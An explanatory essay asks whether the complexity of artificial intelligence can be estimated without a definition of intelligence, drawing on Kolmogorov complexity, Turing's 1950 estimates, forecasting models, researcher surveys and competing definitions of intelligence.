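# Can the complexity of artificial intelligence be estimated without a definition of intelligence?

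## What it means to ask how complex an artificial intelligence must be

To estimate the complexity of artificial intelligence is to estimate how large a machine with human-like abilities must be, or how hard it must be to make. Such estimates are about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing published several in 1950. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, so in all these estimates it is unclear what the machine must be able to do.

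In *What Is the Last Question?* (2018), the last of the online magazine Edge's annual questions, the psychologist Christopher Chabris asked how complex "the initial design of the simplest machine that can learn from experience" must be for the machine to reach at least the intelligence and abilities of a typical human being. His entry is that one sentence, and it gives no answer. "Simplest" makes it a question about a minimum, and "initial design" restricts it to what a designer must specify before the machine starts to learn. Chabris uses the typical human being in place of a definition of intelligence, but leaves "complex" undefined.

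### Four things to count

The complexity of an artificial intelligence can refer to at least four quantities. The first is the description length of the initial design, the number of bits needed to write down the code, the architecture and the learning rule completely. The second is the description length of the trained system, which includes everything the machine has stored since. The third is computing power, which researchers usually count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The fourth is research effort, the years of work people spend before they find a design that works.

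The code that produces a language model can be far shorter than the trained model. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) contains all the code needed to train a modest chatbot like ChatGPT from scratch and serve it on a web page. The code has 333,989 characters in 8,304 lines, or about 2.7 million bits at eight bits per character. The cheapest version trains in just under four hours for about $100, using roughly 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. According to Willison's blog note, also titled *nanochat* (2025), the resulting model has about 561 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. At 16 bits per parameter, a common storage format, the model takes up 9 billion bits, some 3,400 times the length of the code.

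The ratio is not fixed either. Changing three things in the launch script produces a larger model about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and Karpathy has used the same code to train a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The trained system more than triples in size while the design hardly grows. The additional space holds what the model learns from text. Even the $100 model is trained on about 24 gigabytes of text, or 190 billion bits.

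None of these numbers measures research effort. Karpathy could keep the code short because he drew on his own earlier project, on another that had turned it into a competition with a leaderboard, and on decades of work on neural networks, and the character count doesn't include that work. He likens talking to the $100 model to talking to a kindergartener, so these figures don't describe Chabris's machine. But two people who answer "a few million bits" and "several billion" could be describing the same system.

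### The shortest program

The length of Karpathy's code depends partly on how he happened to write it. Mathematicians remove that accident by considering the shortest program possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that produces x and then stops. For a computer U that can run any program,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Any digital file is such a string, a trained network included.

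*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a string that repeats "01" a million times. The Python program `print("01"*1000000)` produces these two million binary digits and has 19 characters, or 152 bits. Ten times as many repetitions would add one character. A record of two million coin tosses is a string of the same length, but it almost certainly has no pattern to exploit. In that case, the shortest program contains the entire string and an instruction to print it, which takes slightly more than two million bits.

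The "almost certainly" follows from a counting argument. Fewer than 2<sup>n−c</sup> programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one in 2<sup>c</sup> of the strings of length n can have a program that short. The chance of saving more than twenty bits is therefore below one in a million. The coin tosses have a far higher Kolmogorov complexity than most useful software of the same length, so high Kolmogorov complexity is not a sign of ability.

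Someone who writes in Lisp will get a different number from someone who writes in Python, but the difference has a limit. Anybody can turn a Lisp program into a Python program by putting a Lisp interpreter, written in Python, in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the string, so

K<sub>Python</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>Lisp</sub>(x) + c for every x,

and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. For long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything else, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large.

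The choice of language is a problem here because initial designs are short. The 2.7 million bits counted for nanochat exclude PyTorch, the library that carries out the network's arithmetic, and the other software the code depends on. The design would be much longer in a bare machine language and only a few characters long in a language with a single command for "train a chatbot". A figure for an initial design therefore means little without a stated language, whereas a figure of many billions of bits for a trained system depends much less on the choice.

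An upper bound on K(x) is easy to find, because the length in bits of any program that produces x is one. The 9 billion bits of the nanochat model are such a bound, and probably a loose one. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) presents evidence that training leaves repeated structure in a network's parameters, which allows a shorter description than a plain list of them.

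No program can compute the exact value of K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof starts by supposing that one exists. This program, with a few lines of search code, might take up a million bits. It goes through all strings in order until it finds one whose complexity exceeds two million bits, then prints that string. Writing the number two million into the program adds about 43 bits. The resulting 1,000,043-bit program prints a string that, by assumption, no program of two million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist.

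Proofs of lower bounds face a similar limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every fixed, consistent set of axioms has a complexity ceiling, and that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string exceeds it. Bédard imagines that the ceiling for standard set theory is 5,000 bits. Nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would then exceed the ceiling, but mathematicians working from those axioms could not prove this for any of them.

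Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so it is an odd fit for machines that learn. If a program generated all its own experience, say by playing a game against itself for a year, everything it had stored by the end would count as barely more complex than the program, because running the program again for the same number of steps and with the same random seed would reproduce it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a different account, in which computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. For example, the simple rule of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update in step, produces moving shapes that such an observer has to learn about separately. On this account, some of a trained system's complexity can come from the computation itself and is not reflected in the length of the system's design.

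### Turing's game and Turing's figures

This theory dates from the 1960s, but Turing had already faced the same problem of estimating the size of something he could not define. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered defining "machine" and "think" by ordinary usage, but rejected the idea because an opinion poll would then decide whether machines can think. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

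Once Turing had fixed the task, he could estimate how large a machine it required. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of binary digits it can hold. The computer at Manchester, one of the first, held about 165,000. Turing said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> for the imitation game, which is about 6,000 times the Manchester computer's capacity and half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. Estimates for the brain ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction, with most of the rest going to visual memories. He therefore added that his figure for the game held "at any rate against a blind man".

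Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that at that pace about sixty workers could do the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. If they worked every day of the year, they would write 1.095 billion digits (60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits), slightly more than the billion needed. With 250 working days a year, they would write 750 million, and the job would take eighty people. The estimate also assumes that his "digits of programme" are binary, and that people must write every bit in the store by hand.

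In the next paragraph, Turing dropped that last assumption and proposed programming a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, put that at some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, and correctly calculated that this was less than 1% of the work of programming an adult mind directly (twenty years is 0.7% of 3,000). Hall thought a billion bits was probably too low for the adult program, but did not find the labour estimate far-fetched. He called Turing's hopes for the child machine "quite optimistic", and in 2007 he could point to half a century of failed attempts at a general learner, though that record has since changed a great deal.

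So Turing dealt with all four kinds of complexity within a couple of pages. The billion digits are the storage of the finished system, and the sixty workers are the effort. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, which covers computing power. Turing gave no number for the complexity of the child machine, the initial design, which is the number Chabris asks for. He wrote only that "opinions may vary as to the complexity which is suitable", and that one could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logic. He also compared its structure to hereditary material, a hint that later writers took up when they turned to the genome.

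### Tests and bounds

A definition of intelligence states what the word means, and so which things are intelligent and why. A measure assigns a number, such as the share of imitation games in which the interrogator guesses right. A test is a procedure that ends in a pass or a fail, and is often a measure with a cut-off. One can adopt a test as an operational definition by declaring that a thing is intelligent if and only if it passes, but Turing did not go that far. For his purposes, success in the game was sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since he granted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose because it was nothing like a man.

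Recent results show that the outcome of a Turing test can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran a randomised three-party version. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play. *Who are you?* (2026) reports this figure and describes the effect as strongly dependent on the prompt. It adds that Turing's five minutes and 70% were part of a forecast for about the year 2000, not rules of the game. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants took more than five minutes, which may explain part of the difference, although the models also differed.

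People can also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study of the test in Finnish, cites earlier imitation games in which second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody would conclude that they were less intelligent. Whether a machine passes depends on its prompt, its judges and the time limit as well as on the machine itself, and a persona prompt adds almost nothing to the size of a system with billions of parameters.

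The kind of estimate a test can support depends on whether passing it is sufficient or necessary for intelligence. If passing is sufficient, the simplest intelligent machine can be no more complex than any machine that passes, so the complexity of a passing machine is an upper bound. The true figure may be lower, since a simpler machine might be intelligent and still fail. If passing is only necessary, every intelligent machine must be at least as complex as the simplest machine that passes, so that machine's complexity is a lower bound. A test that is neither sufficient nor necessary gives no bound.

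Turing's figure of a billion digits of storage is a best guess, although it looks like an upper bound. He had no machine to show, and he based the figure on rough estimates for the brain and a hunch about how much of it thinking uses. A machine that played the imitation game well with a billion digits of storage would have established the figure as an upper bound on the storage needed for the game. To establish it as a lower bound, someone would have to rule out every smaller machine, and there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible programs of only a thousand bits, a number with 302 digits.

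## The argument that without a definition there can be no estimate

Turing reached his billion digits by fixing a task first. A sceptic can object that without such a task, or a definition in its place, nobody is entitled to any figure at all. The argument has three steps:

1. To estimate how complex a thing must be, one has to know which properties it must have.
2. Nobody can specify the properties that make a system intelligent.
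3. So nobody can estimate how complex an artificial intelligence must finally be.

A builder can't price "a building" without knowing whether the client wants a garage or a hospital. The same argument applies to estimates of AI's complexity, whether in bits, FLOP or years of research, though most writers on the difficulty of AI have had years in mind.

### Missing definitions and missing ideas

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, came close to this argument in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007; first version 1998), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human beings. Researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, he wrote, so they could not say in general which computational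 procedures to call intelligent. He also reported that most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed for machines to reach human level, and that the date therefore "cannot be predicted".

McCarthy stated both the second premise and something like the conclusion, but he did not derive one from the other. In his account, the obstacle to prediction is missing ideas, and agreeing on a definition would not supply them. He also estimated one of the quantities without the definition he had just called unavailable. In his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for intelligence if people had known how to program them, which is a guess at an upper bound on the computing power needed. Current methods need far more. At its peak speed of 160 million operations per second, the Cray-1, the fastest computer of the late 1970s, would need almost 8,000 years to train Karpathy's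 $100 chatbot. McCarthy could still be right, since a better method might need far less.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, developed the point about missing ideas by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is work of a known kind, and people predict it fairly well. Video games involve plenty of creative work and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late, because studios have made many games before. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. They found that many forecasts of AI extend a trend in computer speed until it matches some property of the brain, then predict AI for that year. The trend is a matter of grind, but the forecaster also has to show that no insight will be missing once the fast computer exists, and usually doesn't try to.

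Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that no solution was close, and thought any forecast would need far wider error bars than a forecast of grind. They thought AI was even harder to forecast, because the hypothesis was clearly stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody knew which insights AI required. A proof found with the help of AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, after 167 years. Mathematicians had known exactly what they were looking for all along, but this was almost no help in estimating how much work remained. They also couldn't tell from it how long a proof had to be, although any correct proof now puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A perfect definition of intelligence might be just as little help in estimating research effort.

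Armstrong and Sotala also examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 forecasts by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Experts often differed by fifty years, and the fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly improved the forecasts. They allowed that experts might still be more accurate, and with so few forecasts a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

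Some of the scatter in the predictions may come from the lack of a definition. After a talk about the same data, an audience member asked Armstrong whether he had sorted the predictions by what each forecaster meant by AGI. He had not, because sorting would have left too few predictions in each group, so he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI". Two experts who agreed about how the technology would develop could therefore have given dates fifty years apart because they meant different things by AGI.

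They could also simply have been wrong. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field. The conference's organisers expected great progress within months. Armstrong and his colleagues judged this estimate wildly inaccurate, but also the one that a careful reader at the time should have trusted most.

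### Pointing instead of defining

The first premise is too strong. A zookeeper with an elephant and a large enough scale can weigh the elephant without being able to define "elephant". People who cannot say what makes a system intelligent still agree on at least one example, humans. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) uses the fact that a generally intelligent system already exists as a reason to give little weight to the idea that AGI is impossible.

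A complete description of an intelligent specimen gives an upper bound on the complexity needed for intelligence, because it includes whichever properties make the specimen intelligent, even if nobody can identify them. But it also includes everything else. A complete description of an airliner covers the upholstery, the coffee machines and the paint. Someone who doesn't know what flight requires can't remove these and arrive at a glider, so they have only the airliner's figure, which is a correct upper bound but may be thousands of times too high.

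So the premise fails for upper bounds but is harder to dismiss for lower ones, because showing that no simpler machine would do requires knowing which properties the machine must have. Chabris asked for the *simplest* machine, so much of the sceptic's argument still applies to that question.

Pointing to a person as an example of intelligence also requires deciding what the example includes. A person who grew up without language, schooling or tools can do far less than one who had them, so anyone who includes or excludes schooling is deciding which abilities belong to intelligence.

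### A vague destination

Another reply accepts that the target is vague but denies that this matters much yet. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the situation to a road trip, where knowing the destination only roughly makes little difference while it is far away. A driver 2,000 kilometres from Berlin who doesn't know the street might misjudge the distance by 20 kilometres, or 1%, and can still estimate the petrol needed. At the city limits, not knowing the street would matter much more, because the same 20 kilometres would be most of the remaining distance.

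This works if the possible destinations are close together. A driver in California who knows only that the destination is called Springfield is worse off, because there is a Springfield in Missouri and another in Massachusetts, well over 1,500 kilometres farther away. Definitions of intelligence could be close together, like the streets of Berlin, or far apart, like the Springfields.

McCarthy gave a reason to expect the Springfields. He wrote that the programs of his day might have some abilities that children acquire only as teenagers while still lacking some abilities of two-year-olds. If machines acquire abilities in a different order from people, then a definition that requires one particular ability and a definition that omits it can describe machines built decades apart. The two definitions still sound alike to human readers, because people have these abilities together.

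### Estimates that admit ignorance

An estimate can be a probability distribution rather than a single number, and a very wide one if the estimator knows very little. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple version in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He meant it for problems whose difficulty people don't know even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture about sums of primes, or producing a machine superintelligence.

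His model assumes that each problem has a threshold D. Spending D solves the problem and spending less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D, one chooses the smallest amount x at which success is plausible and the largest amount y that might be necessary, and then treats every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is

P(D ≤ z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

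Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI might need anything from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years. That range spans four factors of ten, and each gets a 25% chance. If researchers have already spent 100,000 years of work without success, the two lower factors of ten are ruled out and the other two get 50% each. Doubling the total to 200,000 researcher-years then has a log 2 / log 100, or 15%, chance of being enough. If the worst case were a billion researcher-years, four factors of ten would remain and the chance would be 7.5%. Making the worst case a hundred times larger only halves the answer, so the model can be of some use even to someone who is very unsure about the worst case.

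The model assumes that the problem has a solution. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before expecting it to work. He conceded the point and suggested multiplying the result by the probability that the task is possible. He also said that the flat distribution fails if a slow, repetitive method is sure to succeed. Nobody would need to put in more effort than that method requires, so it again sets an upper bound on effort, and a good deal of the probability is concentrated at that bound. Armstrong and Sotala thought that copying a brain in detail might be such a method.

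Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen were more cautious about what such a model can predict. In *Predicting AGI* (2013), a working paper from the research institute MIRI, they used a related distribution, the Pareto distribution, which also has a long tail of very late dates. They used it to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compared this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off.

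In a fuller model, Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and he treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing it. The simplest way to handle an unknown chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. This has the same effect as having already seen one success and one failure. If the first n trials all fail, the chance of success on the next is 1/(n + 2).

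Davidson counts from 1956, which gives 64 failed years by 2020 and a chance of 1/66 for the next one. The chance that all of the following sixteen years fail as well is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at 20%. The same rule, however, would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Davidson therefore starts from a much lower chance for the first year. His central value is 1/300, equivalent to having seen one success and 299 failures. The product becomes

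363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.96,

and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%. A first-year chance of 1/100 would make it 9%, and 1/1,000 would make it 1.5%.

When Davidson counts trials by growth in researcher-years or computing power instead of by calendar years, his central results rise to 8% and 15%. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left what AI systems can do out of the model, and he listed this among its weaknesses. The 8% therefore leaves out a great deal of evidence from the systems built since then.

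Neither model requires a list of the properties of intelligence, so the first premise fails for probability distributions too. Almost everything in Davidson's model depends on the 1/300, as *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Epoch AI's explanation of his report, also stresses. He took this figure from the record of other ambitious projects, including famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that whole sciences set out to build, and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Deciding that AGI belongs with those projects requires only a rough idea of what AGI is. Davidson admits that his judgements might not change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet. If the method gives about the same answer for a somewhat different machine, it mostly measures how long ambitious research takes rather than anything about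 intelligence.

The data also depend on the definition. Cotton-Barratt counts failure as evidence only if people would have recognised success, and Davidson's model relies on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Few would have disputed that in 2020, but as systems become more capable, whether one counts as AGI depends more on the definition. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* remarked that a system might be an AGI to some degree, and doubted that there was ever a clear first trial.

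Both models concern research effort. Someone could assign probabilities to description lengths in the same way, but would learn much less from failure. On Cotton-Barratt's model, if 100,000 researcher-years have not been enough, the threshold is higher than that. But if researchers have tried many programs under a million bits without success, a successful program of that length may still exist, because they have tried almost none of the possible ones.

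### Choosing among definitions

The second premise is false if it means that nobody can write down a set of properties. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" a few lines before he denied having a solid definition. Davidson defines AGI, and textbooks and company documents contain many more definitions. The premise is much more plausible if it means that nobody can show which definition is right.

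That weaker premise doesn't support the conclusion. A builder asked to price "either a garage or a hospital" can give two prices. Similarly, a researcher can estimate the complexity of a machine under each serious definition of intelligence and report all the results. The important question is how much the estimates differ between definitions. If they are close, nobody needs to choose a definition. Even a wide range is informative, and the researcher can say which part of the definition causes it.

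Surveys of AI researchers offer some evidence on this, though their questions are about dates and not size. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for the project AI Impacts. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks (1,714 answers) and in 2116 for all occupations (774 answers).

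The order of the dates is odd, as is the distance between them. People do their jobs by doing tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the second milestone should not come much later than the first. Yet the gap was even larger in the 2022 survey, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. It already existed in 2016, when 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

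Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed. The questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job that would be among the last machines took over. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

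The same survey also suggests that estimates can differ substantially even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for preset years. For the same "all tasks" milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the way people answer questions about a distant event, since the two definitions require nearly the same machine. This is a reason to trust the forecasts less, but it doesn't prove that everything depends on the definition, or show how far two really different definitions would move a careful estimate. The gap is also modest when expressed as a ratio. Counted from 2023, the two dates are 24 and 93 years away, a factor of about four, which is small for someone unsure of the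 difficulty of AI by a factor of a thousand.

The newest comparable survey uses a more exact target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that its panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defines an AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, expected it in 2047.

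| Source | What the machine must do | Cost allowed | Date of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, better than human workers | Less than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation, better than human workers | Less than human workers | 2116 |
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human | No more than a human | After 2100 |
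| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times human labour | 2050 (experts, if before 2100) |

The institute's target leaves out physical work and allows a higher price, so it should be easier to reach than "every task". Yet its experts gave a later date than the 2023 researchers, even though they answered after about two and a half more years of rapid progress. The comparison is rough, because different people answered and the institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. But the dates in the table are clearly not in order of how demanding the targets are.

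Forecasts about AI would still differ if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and are much less about the machines.

Even the institute's careful wording didn't settle what counts as AGI. A footnote in the same report defines it instead as matching the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard for each task but no longer requires success in every occupation. The institute also asked when more than half of its panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which leaves the decision to an opinion poll, a method Turing had rejected for deciding whether machines can think. A forecaster who expects the machine in 2040 and a long argument about it afterwards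 should answer with a later year. The institute has had trouble with questions of this kind before. After criticism recorded in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, it reworded an earlier result that had read as the probability of an event. The new wording described the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose a given description.

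## Why no list of properties has been agreed

Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence, and none has won general agreement. In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts on human intelligence to define it, and each gave a different definition (Gignac and Szodorai, *Defining intelligence*, 2024). Two decades later the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions. They noticed that experts commonly linked intelligence to an agent's success at some goal in its surroundings, and summarized it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this definition into a formula. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes their work, compares six leading kinds of definition, finds flaws in each and proposes a seventh.

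For *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Monett and Lewis asked professionals from several sectors, including AI researchers and engineers, what they thought of existing definitions. Chen reports that 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the most popular of nine definitions, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, so 44% did not. Respondents could presumably agree with several definitions, so some of the 56% may have preferred another.

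In 2025 *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* presented answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. The three criteria they agreed on most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Only 29% considered the language systems of the time intelligent, though those systems could do at least a little of all three. Researchers can evidently agree on criteria without agreeing on how much of each ability a system needs. Only 16.2% counted building intelligent systems among their research goals, which may be one reason so few feel pressure to settle the matter.

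### What a good definition must do

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced similar confusion over the word "probability" in 1950. He set four requirements for explication, his term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applies these requirements to intelligence.

A definition should stay close to ordinary use. For Wang, this means it must cover an average human being, allow for intelligent animals and machines, and exclude programs that merely sort lists or do arithmetic, because most people don't call those intelligent. It should be exact enough to decide what counts as intelligent, so it can't rest on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking". It should also be fruitful. Carnap meant that scientists should be able to state general laws with it, while Wang wants builders to be able to use it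 to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce. Finally, it should be simple, though Carnap ranked simplicity last and used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which in everyday speech once covered whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed it, which took it further from ordinary use but let them say more that was true of all fish. Moving away from ordinary use is not always worthwhile. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the speed at which someone solves 1,000 equations, which is exact and simple but has little to do with what people mean by the word.

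The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test. His definition is exact, and the tests have been useful in schools and research. But infants, dogs and people who can't read can't take the tests, so by his definition they have no intelligence. Boring admitted that the definition was narrow and accepted this limitation.

Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights. Suppose definition A scores 9 out of 10 for exactness and 4 for closeness to ordinary use, while definition B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A averages 6.5 and B averages 6. If closeness counts double, A averages 5.7 and B averages 6.3. Two researchers can therefore agree on the four requirements and on how well each definition meets them, yet choose different definitions.

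Carnap thought that an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not right or wrong, so he didn't regard this as a mistake on anyone's part. He also concluded that people arguing about probability had been discussing two things, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no wider concept covered both. Wang suspects something similar in AI, where some researchers want to copy the brain, some want a machine that behaves like a person, and others want one that solves hard problems. Progress towards one of these goals need not be progress towards another, and Wang thinks they share the name "AI" mainly for historical reasons.

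### Five definitions and five cases

The differences are easier to see when several definitions are applied to the same cases. Five kinds of definition are common:

- **A list of abilities.** In an editorial of the 1990s that Gignac and Szodorai quote, 52 professors listed reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, a grasp of complex ideas, and the ability to learn fast and to learn from experience.
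- **Success at goals**, as in Legg and Hutter's definition.
- **Learning efficiency.** The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from the old.
- **Adaptation with limited resources.** Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".
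- **Economically valuable work.** The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The table gives the verdicts on a plain reading of each. Several are debatable.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess program | Ant colony | Person who cannot form new memories | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
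| List of abilities | No | No | No | Not on a strict reading | Not on a strict reading |
| Success at goals | Barely | Barely | To some degree | Yes | Yes |
| Learning efficiency | No | No, unless it learns | Slightly | For some skills | Disputed |
| Adaptation with limited resources | No | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Economically valuable work | Hardly | No | No | For few jobs | For some jobs |

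The calculator does poorly under every definition, as most people would want. Wang's explanation is that an unchanging ability, however useful, is the opposite of intelligence. Calculators are harder to rule out under the employment test, because they took over work that people used to do for a living. Wang asks why a job on Nilsson's list should require intelligence when other work done by machines does not.

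A chess program is better at chess than any human but can do nothing else. It does poorly on all five definitions, but would do well on that of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. People have tended to defend such definitions by deciding, once a machine solves a problem, that the problem never needed intelligence. Wang quotes the resulting joke that AI "is whatever hasn't been done yet".

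The definitions differ more sharply over the ant colony. A colony finds food, defends its nest and moves its trails when a food source runs out, although no single ant understands the plan. Wang explicitly includes groups, provided that they adapt through their own experience and not only through evolution. Gignac and Szodorai find adaptation too broad a criterion, and Chen objects that it includes bacteria, or tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure. Legg and Hutter's definition has a related weakness, because success in achieving goals depends on the body as well as the mind. Chen gives the example of a man inside a robot with superhuman strength, who can achieve many more goals than before without being any cleverer.

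The other two cases are the most awkward because they resemble each other. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and over several days he became better at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. If every item on the professors' list were necessary for intelligence, his difficulty with "learn from experience" would count heavily against him. Hardly anyone would conclude that he was unintelligent, so the items can't all be necessary.

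A language model that has finished training has a similar gap. It can use what a user told it a few minutes ago, but its parameters stay fixed, so unless it keeps notes, it starts the next conversation with no memory of the last. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a 2025 assessment of AI models against human abilities that found a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. If this gap doesn't rule out intelligence in Molaison, ruling it out in the model requires some other reason.

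Chollet's definition offers one, since a model reads far more text in training than a person could in a lifetime. Chen objects that the definition would make intelligence decline with age, because children learn better than adults in many respects. Chollet also discounts prior knowledge, which seems to strengthen the objection, because adults bring more such knowledge to most tasks.

Wang's definition leaves it unclear whether the language model is intelligent, for a different reason. In 2019 he criticised deep learning systems because they had trouble learning piece by piece while they worked. He also counts an adjustment as adaptive if past experience supports it, even if the adjustment fails. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, argues for giving more weight to success at tasks because that better fits how people speak of animals and human experts. Giving success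 more weight would also favour the language model.

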